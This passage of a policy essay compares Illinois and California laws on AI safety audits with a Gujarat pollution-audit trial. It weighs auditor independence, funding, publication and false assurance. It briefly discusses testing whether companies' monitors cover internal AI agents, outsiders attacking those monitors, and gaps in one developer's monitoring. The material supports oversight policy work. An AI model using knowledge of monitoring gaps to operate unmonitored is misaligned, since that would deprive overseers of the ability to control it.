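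AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. A covered audit is one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. Its rules on conflicts of interest are more detailed than SB 813's:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count.
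- It may not audit a system that it materially helped to design or operate.
- People working on the audit may not seek or negotiate for a job with the company while the audit is under way.
- The auditor may not assign anyone who held material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months.

The third rule would close part of the gap that Bak-Coleman found in the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist, which did not cover job talks. The rule would still let an auditor start job talks as soon as the audit ended. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited, but the legislature removed that requirement.

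The first rule could matter for Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic's models while selling services built on them. A reasonable observer might well expect that relationship to impair its independence. But the rule would apply only if Accenture were checking controls that California law requires. A general alignment evaluation would probably not count as a covered audit, so the stricter standard may not cover the work where it is most needed.

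Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company. The report must describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received, but the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Members of the public can report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the register, but misconduct will be hard for the public to recognise if they haven't seen the report. The auditor's employees are better placed to recognise it, and the law protects them from retaliation if they report a violation.

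Neither law limits audits to models on public sale, so a California auditor could examine agents that a company uses only internally. But SB 813 requires no audit, and AB 1405 governs only audits that happen for other reasons. Neither law requires an auditor to test an agent monitor. SB 813 comes somewhat closer because it calls for auditors who can assess the risks of a system in operation, not just check whether a company followed its own procedures.

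### Applying the four questions

| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor? | Who sees the result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The regulator, but rarely in practice | The factory and the regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | A random draw | A central pool | Engineers who repeat 20% of the readings | The factory and the regulator |
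| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | No repeat tests | The state and, with redactions, the public |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | The company may pay | The state can withdraw a designation | No rule on findings |
| California AB 1405 | The company, from registered auditors | The company may pay | The state can investigate complaints | The company |

Neither Illinois nor California has taken the choice of auditor away from the company or required a common fund for audits. Both states are following normal practice. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly. The Gujarat trial is evidence that this arrangement can fail badly.

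The Illinois audits will not necessarily be as bad as Gujarat's. AI evaluation is a small field, and an evaluator caught hiding a serious fault could lose its reputation with every client and with the public. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can have more effect in markets with few auditors, but add that very concentrated audit markets in the United States have not reliably produced good reports. A more definite advantage for Illinois is that outside experts and the company's rivals will be able to read each published audit, and some will have strong reasons to look for mistakes.

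Voluntary agreements such as the White House Accord and OpenAI's November contracts do not fill the gap, because companies can decline to sign them. The Illinois Act at least requires developers to have an audit, though it may be less thorough than what METR or Apollo Research can do with access to training records.

### The case against mandatory audits

Opponents argue that governments are requiring audits before anyone has settled how to do them. At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because no objective standards or professional frameworks existed for judging the auditors. She warned that a register of auditors would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, said at the same hearing that businesses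 could not function without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI systems.

Accounting shows that outside audits can become routine, but accountants have agreed rules for what counts as revenue. No comparable rules exist for what counts as a monitored agent or a fair test attack, and companies already count these differently.

The timetable strengthens Bennett's objection. Illinois's audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, the day by which California must publish its criteria for expert auditors. California's register and its detailed rules on conflicts of interest start a year later. The first Illinois auditors will therefore have to follow "generally accepted" standards while the standards most relevant to their work are still new or unfinished.

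Waiting for better standards also has a drawback, because auditors learn what to measure partly by doing audits. METR, for example, found the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring only by working inside the company. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the law requires one. If developers published their methods from these trials, regulators would have a better source to draw on than accounting practice.

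The Gujarat trial also shows that good technical standards aren't enough. Auditors there had an official limit for each pollutant, standard equipment and a fixed report format, yet they falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Better standards would specify what an AI auditor should test, but would not remove any incentive the auditor had to report a pass.

Cost is a second objection. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the Gujarat reform at roughly $1,300 per factory and its benefits at about $7,300, though they stress that both figures are tentative. The benefit of AI audits is much harder to estimate because it depends on the chance of preventing rare and possibly enormous harm. The cost will vary with the audit's depth, and a thorough one might need several specialists for months and a good deal of the developer's engineering time.

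Illinois limits the burden by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million. If a thorough audit cost a hypothetical $5 million, it would take 1% of annual revenue for a company at that threshold and 0.1% for one ten times larger, which large developers could afford. A bigger problem is that the audit would cost more than the maximum fine for a single violation, so a company that cared only about money might skip it or buy a cheap one that barely satisfied the law.

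A shortage of staff may be a more serious problem than the expense. Compulsory compliance audits will compete for the people who now investigate incidents and try to defeat monitors. An evaluator who spends three months confirming that a company published its framework on time can't spend that time looking for unmonitored agents. California's SB 813 tries to limit duplication by letting one audit satisfy several similar requirements where practicable. Illinois could save more of the specialists' time by leaving routine paperwork to accountants and reserving specialists for technical tests.

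The third objection is that an audit can create false assurance, and the evidence from Gujarat supports it. For more than a decade, the state's audit system produced official-looking reports that showed most readings within the legal limit, when the true readings were much worse. The regulator had stopped trusting the reports, so factories were paying for documents that did little except satisfy the audit requirement.

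An AI audit could mislead people more easily. They might read in a headline that a developer passed its independent safety audit when the auditor established only that the company followed its own framework. The statement of limitations that AB 1405 requires would help if the public could read it. A similar statement would do more good in Illinois, which publishes the audits. SB 813 also requires the state to make clear that it is not endorsing any AI system by publishing its criteria.

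### What a stronger rule could borrow

Illinois and California have between them enacted much of what a Gujarat-style system would need. Illinois requires an audit and publication of the result. It can also charge large developers fees, divided proportionally among them, to cover the cost of administering the Act. California is creating a list of qualified auditors and a way to remove bad ones. A future law could use similar fees to pay for the audits themselves and have a public body assign each developer an auditor from the list for two or three years.

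A second auditor could then repeat a random fifth of the tests, and the first auditor would not know in advance which ones. If five developers each paid $6 million a year into the fund, the $30 million could buy five audits at $5 million each and leave $5 million for the repeat tests.

This would cost more than the current Illinois system, and it would require a lot of trust in the body that assigns the auditors, which could have its own political or industry ties. Companies would also have to give evaluators they had not chosen access to some of their most sensitive systems. The law would need strict security rules and a quick way to settle objections to a particular auditor, without letting a company reject candidates until it gets the one it wants.

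The law would also have to set some requirements itself, such as a minimum share of internal agent activity that companies' monitors must cover and a yearly test of those monitors with attacks devised by outsiders. Otherwise, even an auditor whom the company had neither chosen nor paid would be checking it only against its own promises.
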